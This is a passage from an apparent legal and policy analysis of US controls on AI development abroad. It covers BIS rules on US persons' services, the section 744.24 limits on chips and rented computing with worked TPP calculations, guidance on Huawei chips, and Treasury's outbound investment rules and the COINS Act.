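In a binding rule issued in November 2026, BIS added section 744.24, which covers chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. BIS mentions no change for engineers or other service providers in its summary of the rule, and Morrison Foerster lists none among the main changes. The warning to US persons therefore appears to stand, still without a threshold.

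### Two attempts to widen the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already proposed a broader control in July 2024. Its *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) would have required US persons to get licences to support certain military end users, military production and intelligence end users, in addition to military intelligence. BIS also proposed to clarify the definition of support. Under the proposal, an American might have needed a licence to build a logistics model for an ordinary Chinese army unit.

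BIS had not adopted the proposal by mid-August 2026. It had last amended section 744.6 in January 2025, and the section still covered only military intelligence. BIS could adopt the proposal without a new statute, because Congress has authorised controls relating to military, security and intelligence services. Even then, an American could work for a commercial laboratory that had none of these services as customers.

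The ENFORCE Act, a bill introduced in the House in 2024, would have let BIS require licences for exports of AI systems that may pose national security risks, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute. It would also have allowed controls on US persons, such as requiring American AI laboratories to carry out security checks before collaborating with laboratories linked to the Chinese military.

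The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A few months earlier, CEPA, a Washington policy institute, had described a bipartisan bill on AI model controls as stalled. It suggested that the administration might not need the bill because existing rules could already block models that assist weapons development. When Lutnick ordered Anthropic to seek licences in June 2026, he relied on older powers rather than any express authority over AI systems.

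### What the chipmaking controls did

In October 2022 BIS informed US persons, by public notice, that certain help for advanced chip factories in China needed a licence because it could involve support for weapons of mass destruction. The requirement applied even if the person did not know of any weapon. Under the current text, it applies if the person knows that an item will help develop or produce chips at a plant where advanced production takes place and which belongs to a company from Macau or a D:5 country. For some kinds of chipmaking equipment, it applies regardless of end use.

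Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Later that month, newspapers reported that Yangtze Memory, a Chinese maker of memory chips, had asked Americans in core technical posts to leave. So a rule of this kind can quickly affect staffing, even at a foreign company. It is harder to judge how much the departures slowed Chinese chipmaking, because BIS restricted equipment sales at the same time. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that semiconductor controls as a whole can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

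The current rule is narrower than the first reactions suggest. It applies to people who authorise shipments, or deliver or service items, but not to administrative or clerical work. BIS also exempts individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in listed partner countries, unless the employer is majority-owned by a company from Macau or a D:5 country. An American can therefore do work for a Dutch equipment maker that she could not do for a Chinese one.

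The comparison with AI is imperfect. Chip factories depend on complicated foreign machines and lose a great deal when the manufacturer's engineers stop maintaining them. A developer training a model depends more on the people who choose the data, write the code and decide how to run the training. If BIS copied the chip rule's wording, the new rule would cover a technician who repairs the computers but not the researcher who designs the training run. To cover the researcher, BIS would need the broader language about contracts, services and employment.

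### An American engineer in Singapore

The US engineers in case D may work for the laboratory today, provided they do not know that their work may help a listed weapons programme or military-intelligence user. The laboratory's Chinese ownership does not by itself make the job unlawful. If one of them learned that the parent company had promised the model to a Chinese army intelligence unit, she would need a licence to continue, even though she works in Singapore and the model is not subject to the EAR. BIS would review her application under a presumption of denial.

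Under the May 2025 statement, it also matters who ordered the training. If the parent company in China commissioned the model, the laboratory is training it on behalf of a party headquartered in a D:5 country. If the laboratory is building the model for its own business, it is less clear whether it is acting for such a party, because the statement refers to a party's headquarters and omits the "ultimate parent" test that BIS uses in its chip rules. In either case, the engineer would be wise to ask who the customers are, because BIS can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

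To stop a US person from working for an AI developer based in a D:5 country, regardless of the customer, BIS would have to require a licence for developing models above some amount of training compute for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in such a country. It would need to define development to include training code and data selection but exclude payroll work. It would also have to explain how commercial training could support weapons of mass destruction or a foreign military, security or intelligence service. The chip rule is a precedent for that reasoning, and BIS began that explanation in its May 2025 statement. The argument would be much stronger for a model with demonstrated skill in weapons design than for one built for literary translation.

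### A volunteer who fixes code

American programmers have ordinary reasons to work on Chinese releases. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Hedlin also cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

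Suppose a programmer in Ohio finds an error in the code that accompanies the case C model and publishes a correction for everyone to use. Because the correction is published, it is not subject to the EAR. Section 744.6 could still apply if fixing the code is a "service", which BIS does not limit to paid work. But she needs a licence only if she knows that the work may assist a listed user, and ordinarily she does not.

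Her legal position changes if one of the model's maintainers tells her that a Chinese military-intelligence unit needs the correction for its drones. BIS excluded published information and fundamental research from the chipmaking paragraphs of section 744.6, but not from the general prohibitions. The First Amendment might still protect her. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, partly because the ban covered help coordinated with a group but not independent speech. By that reasoning, the government could probably stop her from working privately with the unit's engineers, but it would have more difficulty stopping her from posting a correction that anyone may read.

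A new rule on contributors would have to make the same distinction. BIS could exempt public contributions and require a licence for private technical help to named developers, or to developers of models above a threshold. Without the exemption, volunteers would have to guess whether a bug report or a translated manual counts as support.

### A repository that hosts the files

A US repository may host the weights in cases B and C today. "Storing" is one of BIS's examples of support, so hosting could count as a service, but again only with the required knowledge. If knowing in a general way that anybody can download its files were enough, a repository would have to remove every capable model, including American ones. But if a Chinese military-intelligence unit opened a paid account under its own name and stored private versions of a model there, the repository would be serving a user it could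 identify, and the original model being public would not protect it.

If BIS wanted Chinese models taken down, it would have to identify the developers or the class of models and state that hosting their public files counts as support. It would also have to decide what happens to versions that Americans have fine-tuned, which may contain years of American work. The rule would face First Amendment claims from Americans who want to use the files.

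Khawam argues that export controls on open-weight models can still work, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. An American repository is a poor chokepoint because foreign developers can publish their models elsewhere. Alibaba, for example, runs its own repository, ModelScope.

### A cloud company that serves the model

An American cloud company can also run a published Chinese model on its own servers and sell access to it, but it needs a licence to serve any customer it knows is a Chinese military-intelligence unit. This applies even though the model is public and only its answers leave the server. BIS's older view that remote use of software is not an export, which the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), does not remove the requirement, because section 744.6 covers any service to such a customer.

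BIS can therefore already control access for a small group of users, as Commerce claimed in June 2026 that it could for all foreigners. The company does not need a licence under this section to serve a Brazilian bank. If it also rents chips to the Chinese developer to train the next model, the May 2025 warning and the newer controls on rented computing become relevant.

Before writing a broader rule, BIS would have to decide whether to target the developer or dangerous customers. It could hurt the developer by forbidding American companies to share revenue with it or give it technical support. But a cloud company that downloads a model under a permissive licence may pay the developer nothing, so a ban on serving the model would mostly hurt the cloud company's own customers. If BIS were worried about dangerous customers, limiting the rule to Chinese models would make little sense, since those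 customers could do as much harm with an American one.

The rule would also have to address foreign subsidiaries, which are not US persons. The company could move the service to a subsidiary in Singapore, although any American engineers working there would still need licences. If BIS wanted to keep those engineers from running the service, it would have to remove the chip rule's exemption for individual employees of American companies.

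### Talent, vagueness and citizenship

Critics usually object that restricting people drives away talent the United States wants to keep. A permanent resident with an offer from a Beijing laboratory might give up her residency to accept it, and another researcher might decide never to apply for residency. Supporters can reply that once an experienced engineer has taught her know-how to a foreign team, nobody can take it back. That is a good reason to restrict someone who has run a very large training project, but a poor one to restrict ordinary programming, for which the laboratory in case D could hire a Singaporean. An essay in Just Security argues that controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when developer networks "span every continent".

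Vagueness is the more serious problem with the present rules. Two groups of lawyers read the May 2025 statement so differently that a cautious engineer may turn down legal work. BIS accepts requests for advisory opinions, which helps a large company with a compliance department but is not much use to someone fixing code in their spare time. A compute threshold and a list of named developers would remove much of the uncertainty, but a developer could stay below the threshold or work through an unlisted company.

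Researchers have a similar complaint. Microsoft and Google, according to CEPA, argue that restricting open models would damage global collaboration on talent, research and safety. BIS could partly address this by copying the chip rule's exclusion for published information and fundamental research. Cremean points to a test in another part of the Act that requires officials to consider how far a technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. Congress wrote the test for emerging technologies, not the activities of US persons, but it is sensible here too. A control on joint research intended for publication would do badly on this test because foreign laboratories could read the results anyway.

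Finally, people can stop being US persons. If a citizen renounces citizenship or a permanent resident surrenders that status, section 744.6 no longer applies to their work outside the United States. The control is therefore least effective against people who are strongly committed to a foreign employer. Supporters of the control can reply that renunciation may have serious consequences for a person's taxes and family, and that few people will accept them for a job. That is probably true of an engineer with children at school in California, but less so of a founder who has already moved to Shanghai. Renunciation does not affect the controls on items, however. If the founder left with an American laboratory's unpublished weights on a drive, those weights would still be a US-origin item subject to the EAR in Shanghai.

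## Controls on chips and rented computing used for training abroad

No current US rule stops the Chinese company in case B from publishing the weights it trains in Malaysia. But it trains them on rented Nvidia chips, which BIS can control. Chips are easier to regulate than weights because somebody has to buy, ship and power them.

Until November 2026 this indirect route had a large gap. BIS required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, but the same company could rent those chips in a third country without a licence because BIS did not regard computing over the internet as an export. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, argued in a January debate that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

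The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so details may still change.

### What section 744.24 requires

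The rule's main addition is section 744.24, which requires a licence when a transaction meets these conditions:

- The item is an advanced chip or a computer in control-list entries 3A090 or 4A090, or one of certain related items, including software and technology. High-bandwidth memory is excluded.
- Someone exports, reexports or transfers the item in-country.
- The item is for a data centre, anywhere, that directly or indirectly provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to or for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.
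- The person making the transaction knows this at the time.

The rule covers indirect access, so it still applies when a Chinese company rents through a reseller in Singapore, as long as the person supplying the chips knows about the arrangement. It also applies when the chips are built into a foreign-made server. Morrison Foerster calls the control a "see-through" provision because the usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers' ownership.

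The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case, so the new control is not a ban. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. How much the new control restricts Chinese developers will depend heavily on how many licences BIS grants.

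BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for online stores or videos for social media, because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent a large cluster to rank its products. The provider may have trouble checking that the retailer does nothing else with the cluster, because the same chips can train a language model and cloud providers often cannot see what their customers are running.

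### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing the threshold by that figure gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

A provider can therefore supply up to 758 H100s without exceeding the threshold. For the newer B200, which has a TPP of roughly 36,000, the limit is 333 chips.

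At 16-bit precision, a cluster at the threshold has a peak speed of 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. At 30% of that speed, it would take about 89 days to do the 1.7 × 10^24 operations needed to train Qwen3-8B, and fourteen years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2025 rule for weights. The new rule can therefore affect much smaller projects than the 2025 one.

TPP measures the speed of the chips and ignores how long they are used. A developer could rent 750 H100s for two years, perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations at the same utilisation, and never exceed the threshold. Another developer would exceed it by renting 1,000 for a weekend. Few companies would want to spend two years training one model, but the threshold is still only a rough measure of what a customer can train.

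BIS also leaves unclear whose computing is added together, referring in one place to "companies" and in another to "an entity". Two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 400 H100s in the same building would have about 6.3 million TPP each and 12.7 million together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to D:5 customers from the rest, and expects how computing is added up to be a major subject of comments.

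### Case B under the rule

Suppose the Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s from a Malaysian provider. The chips have a combined TPP of 31.6 million, more than two and a half times the threshold. Training a language model does not fall under the recommender exemption. Who needs a licence depends on when the chips arrived and what the provider used them for.

If the chips are still in a warehouse in Taiwan, the company shipping them needs a licence. If they are already in Malaysia serving local banks, the provider needs a licence before it switches them to the Chinese company, because the change of use counts as an in-country transfer even though the chips do not move. The Chinese company does not normally apply for the licence, because it neither ships the chips nor controls the data centre.

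If the provider was already renting the chips to the Chinese company before the rule was published, BIS gives it 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it doesn't have the licence by then, it must stop or "face future export restrictions", even if it has applied.

With 700 H100s, or 11.1 million TPP, the rental would need no licence under section 744.24. If the company rented 600 H100s at each of two sites, the need for a licence would depend on whether the sites were "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The sites would probably count as linked if the company trained one model across both, and their combined 19 million TPP would exceed the threshold. Sites rented from two unconnected providers to train separate models would probably not count as linked.

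A separate rule now requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The rule has no TPP threshold and applies whether or not the provider has Chinese customers, so a Malaysian provider would need a licence even for one new H100 for a local hospital.

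Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. An American cloud company could therefore send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor could buy them. But the exemption does not cover section 744.24, so the American company would still need a licence to supply the 2,000 chips for the Chinese developer.

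Section 744.24 does not affect the French company in case A when it trains for itself in France. The Singapore laboratory in case D has a Chinese owner, so computing it rents counts toward the threshold if the provider uses covered chips. Buying the chips instead would not avoid the controls, because BIS already required a licence to supply them to companies with a Chinese parent.

A Chinese developer might also respond by designing its own chip and paying a foreign factory to make it. BIS anticipated this and requires factories to presume that certain advanced chips fall in the top category of 3A090. The new rule gives designers in restricted destinations fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

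### Why BIS does not have to call access an export

Commerce's June 2026 order that Anthropic cut off foreign users depended on treating a user's access to a model as an export. Section 744.24 regulates the shipment of a chip, or a change in its use, so BIS does not have to make that argument. The Chinese company's remote access matters only because it is part of how the data centre will use the chip. BIS controls shipments for military intelligence in much the same way.

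The interim final rule leaves the 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions formally intact. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. A provider can continue to offer remote access only if its chips were lawfully supplied for that purpose.

The legal argument is strongest for new shipments. It is reasonably strong when a provider changes customers, if serving a Chinese developer counts as a different end use from serving a Malaysian bank. BIS can define end uses broadly, but a provider might answer that its use of the chips, renting out computing, has not changed.

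That answer is more convincing for a provider that served Chinese customers from the start. Its chips have not moved and its customers have not changed, so it is hard to identify a new transfer for BIS to license. This may explain why a provider that misses the deadline faces "future export restrictions". BIS could refuse it more chips without proving that each day of continued service was a violation. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments "significant but contestable".

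The approach also depends on where the chips are. If an American provider bought its chips in the United States and installed them in Virginia, renting them to a Chinese company involves no export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country, so section 744.24 would seem not to apply. BIS may therefore have a better legal basis for stopping a Chinese developer from renting H100s in Malaysia than in Virginia. The controls on US persons could still apply in Virginia if the provider knew that the training was for a listed weapons or military-intelligence use.

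### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give BIS direct authority over remote access by adding it to the Export Control Reform Act alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network connection to reach an item from another location, if the item is subject to US jurisdiction and the Commerce Secretary has determined that its use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

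Under the bill, the location of the chip would no longer matter, so BIS could require a licence for the Chinese company to use computers in Virginia. It could also cover existing providers in Malaysia without identifying a new transfer. BIS would have to write regulations before any licence requirement applied. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of the risk, the method of control and the likely economic effects, but would not need their approval.

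The bill's definition of remote access is broader than the House debate suggested. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told members that remote access meant access by foreign persons of concern from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The text that the House passed refers to "a foreign person" and contains no list of countries. BIS could write a narrow regulation, but the bill would also let the agency regulate access by people from other countries, such as Canada.

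The bill also covers more than chips, because the Act's definition of an item includes software and technology. With this authority, Commerce could have required a licence for foreigners to use Fable 5 on American servers without arguing that they received the model. The Secretary would still have had to make the finding of risk.

Read literally, the bill might even affect people who use foreign models. When a Brazilian customer sends a prompt to the French company in case A, the answer comes from a model running on Nvidia chips in Paris. The French weights are not subject to the EAR, but the chips are. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for them. BIS could argue that the customer is remotely accessing the chips. The sponsors gave no sign of wanting to regulate such customers, and a court might decide that "access to an item"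 means more than receiving the results of someone else's use of it. Congress could settle the question by limiting the definition to people who control the chips or run their own programs on them.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, the last stage listed in PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*. A companion bill, S. 3519, had been before the Senate since December 2025, and FDD Action endorsed both bills on 25 June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

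Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the House bill, also tried to add its text to what was apparently the annual defence bill, through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The prospects looked poorer in the Senate. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news item from Senator Banks' office, named three other chip bills expected in the Senate's version, but not the Remote Access Security Act. The November rule went ahead under the older powers over exports and transfers.

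A company challenging the rule could quote the bill's supporters. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) published a statement that foreigners could train models by accessing US-controlled chips and that BIS had "no authority to require a license". BIS would reply that the statement concerned access, whereas the new rule regulates shipments and changes of use. That reply is stronger for a chip that has not yet shipped than for one that has already served the same Chinese customer for two years.

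### The warning about Huawei's Ascend chips

None of this would prevent the company in case C from training on Huawei chips in China. Chinese developers own such chips or rent them at home, so no American supplier has to apply for a licence. BIS has tried to discourage the use of these chips mainly through guidance issued on 13 May 2025, the same day as its warning about training for military purposes.

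The guidance relies on General Prohibition Ten of the EAR, which forbids anyone, foreign or American, to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. As with stolen goods, a later user can be liable for knowingly dealing with something that another person obtained illegally.

BIS reasoned that a Chinese chip fast enough to fall under entry 3A090 was probably subject to the EAR under the direct product rules. Sending the design to the factory, or the finished chip back to the designer, might have required a licence, and BIS thought someone had probably made such a transfer without one. BIS named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D in its guidance. Before using such a chip, a company was supposed to confirm with its supplier that the necessary licences existed.

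Commerce initially announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon replaced that sentence with a warning about the risk of using advanced Chinese chips, after which China objected that the guidance was discriminatory. The revised wording is closer to the law. To prove a violation, BIS would have to show that the particular chip was subject to the EAR, that someone broke the rules in making or supplying it, and that the user knew about that violation. The guidance makes the user's knowledge easier to prove, but a general warning does not establish how a particular chip was made.

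The guidance probably works best on companies outside China that have something to lose. A Malaysian provider that also wants Nvidia chips has good reason to avoid an Ascend cluster, even if it doubts that BIS could prove a case. A developer in Shenzhen that cannot get Nvidia's best chips anyway has much less reason to avoid one.

### Can a violation taint the weights?

Suppose the Malaysian provider in case B ignores section 744.24 and switches 2,000 H100s to the Chinese company without a licence. The company knows there is no licence and trains its model on the chips anyway. The provider has made an unlicensed transfer, and the company may have violated General Prohibition Ten by using the chips. The company then publishes the model, and a university in Ohio downloads it. Has the university acquired something illegal?

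A university that runs or shares a company's published model almost certainly does not violate General Prohibition Ten, even if it has read in a newspaper that the company trained the model on chips involved in an export violation. The prohibition covers only items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. The violation must also have occurred in connection with the item that someone uses or transfers. Here it concerned the chips, which the university neither uses nor transfers.

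The result is probably the same if the weights stay closed and abroad, because the direct product rule that once connected such weights to the United States is gone. A copy stored on a server in Virginia is a closer case because it is subject to the EAR while it is there, but BIS would still need to show a violation connected with the weights as well as with the chips that trained them.

Supporters of stricter enforcement could object that this lets the developer keep the most valuable result of its violation. A fine might be far less than the model is worth, and returning the chips does not undo the training. They could also argue that "in connection with" is a broad phrase and that the purpose of the illegal transfer was to produce the weights.

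The purpose of the transfer is a reasonable ground for punishing the people who made it, but a poor one for extending the prohibition to everyone who later uses the weights. The same reasoning would extend it to every model distilled from those weights, and perhaps to every program written with their help. BIS could write a rule that covered the weights and nothing derived from them, but General Prohibition Ten has no such limit, which suggests that it was never meant to cover weights. It applies to the item involved in the violation and does not mention things made with that item.

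Restoring the 2025 rule would again make large closed models trained on listed chips subject to the EAR, and BIS could then argue that the unlicensed training was a violation in connection with both the chips and the weights.

A developer convicted of an export violation could lose its rights in the weights. US courts can order a convicted defendant to forfeit property derived from the violation, and a prosecutor might argue that the weights qualify. The government would first have to bring the developer before a US court and convict it. Taking over the developer's rights would also achieve little once thousands of other people had lawful copies.

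In case C, any violation happened before training began, when somebody made or supplied the Huawei chips. The Chinese company may be using chips that BIS considers unlawful, but its published weights are no more subject to the EAR than those in case B. An American who downloads the weights and runs them on other hardware is not using a Huawei chip.

The rules are less clear for an American who pays the Chinese company for online access. Her prompts run on its servers, and if those servers contain Ascend chips, BIS could say that she is using them. She could answer that the company uses the chips and she uses only the service, which fits BIS's older view of cloud computing. She would also be liable only if she knew about the chips and about a probable violation in their supply. The risk to an ordinary customer seems small, but it is greater than the risk of downloading the same model. An American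 engineer who operates the Ascend cluster would have a much weaker defense.

If BIS wants to use chips to control weights, it would do better to write conditions into its licences. It could let the Malaysian provider rent out the 2,000 H100s on condition that the provider releases the finished weights only to an approved customer, or keeps them in Malaysia. A provider that broke the condition would violate its licence and could lose access to further chips. The condition would bind the provider but would not make the weights subject to the EAR. In case C, BIS has no licence to attach such a condition to.

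## Controls on US investment in foreign AI developers

The laboratory in case D has an American venture investor, whom the Treasury Department can regulate without claiming jurisdiction over the laboratory's model. Treasury's outbound investment rule, Part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, took effect on 2 January 2025. It bans some US investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies and requires investors to notify Treasury of others within 30 days of closing. Investments that only require notice don't need approval. A prohibited investment can go ahead only if Treasury exempts it.

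### Who has to comply

The rule binds US persons, a term it defines much as the EAR do. This definition excludes foreign subsidiaries, but the rule gives their American parents two duties. According to the text in AGORA's *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)*, the parent must notify Treasury of any investment by the subsidiary that the parent would have to report if it invested directly. It must also take "all reasonable steps" to prevent the subsidiary from making any investment that the parent could not lawfully make. An American company therefore cannot avoid the rule by investing through a subsidiary in Singapore, although it can sometimes avoid the controls on services by moving the work there.

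A company counts as the parent if it holds more than half of the votes in the subsidiary or on its board. Suppose an American company owns 60% of a Hong Kong holding company, which owns 55% of an investment company in Singapore. The rule credits a parent with everything its subsidiary holds, so the Singapore company is under American control, even though multiplying the two shares gives 33%. If the American company owned exactly half of the holding company, its share of the Singapore company would be 27.5%, and it would have no duties for that company.

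Treasury's first penalty under the rule concerned an investment by a subsidiary. In April 2025, a Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI and robots. The investment was lawful, but Amidi had to notify Treasury and did not. Treasury fined Amidi $200,000, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026).

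The rule also binds Americans who work for foreign investors. An American partner in a London fund may not knowingly direct an investment that would be prohibited for a US person, so she has to stay out of the decision.

### Which transactions count

The rule covers purchases of shares and of interests that may convert into shares, such as convertible notes. Converting a note can count as a separate transaction, which the investor must check separately. Loans count only if they give the lender rights that an ordinary lender would not have, such as a share of the profits or a board seat. The rule also covers joint ventures anywhere in the world with Chinese partners, some purchases of land or other assets in China, and some stakes in foreign funds that are likely to invest in Chinese technology.

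Publicly traded shares are generally exempt. An American can buy Alibaba shares on the New York Stock Exchange, for example, even though Alibaba trains the Qwen models.

The rule generally applies only if the investor knows that the company is covered, but Treasury also considers what a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed. It looks at what the investor asked, what contractual assurances the investor sought, and whether the investor ignored evasive answers. A fund that never asks how much compute was used to train a model therefore risks violating the rule.

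### What makes a company a covered foreign person

The rule calls the companies it covers "covered foreign persons". Most of them have a connection to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and carry out one of the activities the rule lists.

A company is connected to China if it is organised there, has its headquarters or principal place of business there, or is at least half owned by Chinese persons. Chinese citizens count towards that half unless they are also US citizens or permanent residents. A Singapore company whose Chinese founders hold 51% of the shares is therefore connected to China even if the founders all live in Singapore.

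A company outside China can also be covered because of its holdings. For example, a London company that owns shares in two Chinese AI developers and gets 30% of its revenue from one and 25% from the other is covered, because the combined share is over half. The same test applies to net income, capital spending and operating expenses.

### The tests for AI

A Chinese company that develops an AI system falls under the rule because of the system's training compute or its intended use.

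| Test | Notice | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences |
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Designed for such a use, among others | Designed only for such a use, or the developer intends it |
| Other uses | Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | None |

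The compute threshold for notice was the lowest Treasury had proposed, according to the National Law Review. A model with 8 billion parameters passes it after about 2 trillion tokens of training, so it covers most serious language models. The tests based on a model's use have no minimum amount of compute, so a US investor in a robot maker may have to notify Treasury even if the company's model is very small.

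DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how the compute thresholds work. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the standard estimate is

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about 33 times the threshold for notice and a third of the threshold for prohibition. An American buying a private stake in a company whose largest model was V3 would have to notify Treasury, but the rule would not ban the purchase based on compute alone. Using all 671 billion of V3's parameters in the calculation would wrongly give 6 × 10^25, which is above the prohibition threshold. The rule also prohibits a deal that would otherwise need only notice if the developer is on certain US blacklists, including the Entity List.

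Pillsbury's *Treasury Outbound Investment Final Rule* explains that fine-tuning another developer's model for internal, non-commercial purposes triggers neither the rule's notice requirement nor its prohibition, unless those purposes are among the sensitive ones, such as military use or robot control. Treasury has not defined exactly where internal, non-commercial use ends.

### The COINS Act

The 2025 rule rests on an executive order, which a later president could revoke. On 18 December 2025 Congress gave the programme its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The order had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump* also rested on IEEPA. That ruling did not concern investment, but Treasury no longer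 has to depend on IEEPA. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* concludes that ending the programme would now effectively require congressional approval. However, the Act's provisions last only seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*.

The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries of concern. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) also lists Venezuela, for as long as the Maduro regime remained in power. The Act also adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered, and changes the definition of a covered foreign person and the list of exceptions. Investors will be able to ask Treasury confidentially whether a planned deal is covered, according to Latham & Watkins'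 *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025), which would help when ownership or compute makes the answer unclear.

None of this takes effect until Treasury issues new regulations, which the Act requires by 13 March 2027. Treasury proposed them on 22 October 2026 in *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) and is taking comments until 7 December. According to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), the existing rule stays in force in the meantime, and the new one would not be retroactive. The proposed list of countries leaves out Venezuela.

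### A ban without thresholds

Treasury proposes to drop the AI tests based on compute and use from its outbound investment rules. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) reports that the proposal would bar US persons from making covered investments in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence" (AI) system. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) describes the term as covering anything that runs on a model, from agent software to drones.

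The existing definition is nearly that broad, because it covers any software or tool that operates even partly by using AI. The thresholds and use tests keep the current rule from reaching a company in Hangzhou that adds a chatbot to its payroll software. Without them, an American fund could not buy a private stake above the minimum size in that company.

Rhodium Group attributes the change to how quickly the technology changes, which makes it hard to identify advanced models by any single number. Investors may also be unable to check compute figures, and a developer that distils another company's model can get a capable system with relatively little training of its own. A flat ban would avoid both problems, but it would stop many investments with no obvious military significance, and Treasury would no longer receive investors' notices about smaller AI companies.

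The proposal would apply only to investments of more than $50,000 and would exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, Associated Press). Amidi's fund would still have been above that minimum.

Other changes concern companies that are Chinese in practice but not formally. Treasury would cover a company that a Chinese person can direct by contract or other means, even without owning half of it. It would also broaden "principal place of business" to include the place where a company mainly does business, wherever its formal headquarters are. Rhodium Group thinks Treasury probably wants to avoid repeating its trouble with Manus.

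### Manus and the move to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that independently carries out tasks such as research and website building. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In spring 2025 the California venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company without notifying Treasury. Treasury then asked Benchmark whether the rule covered the deal and, if not, why not, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025).

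Several law firms had told Benchmark that it did not have to give notice. They argued that Manus was a "wrapper", a product built on models that Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others had trained, and that the company only fine-tuned some of those models. They also argued that Manus was not really based in China. Its parent was incorporated in the Cayman Islands, its employees worked in four countries, and it kept its data on Western companies' servers outside China.

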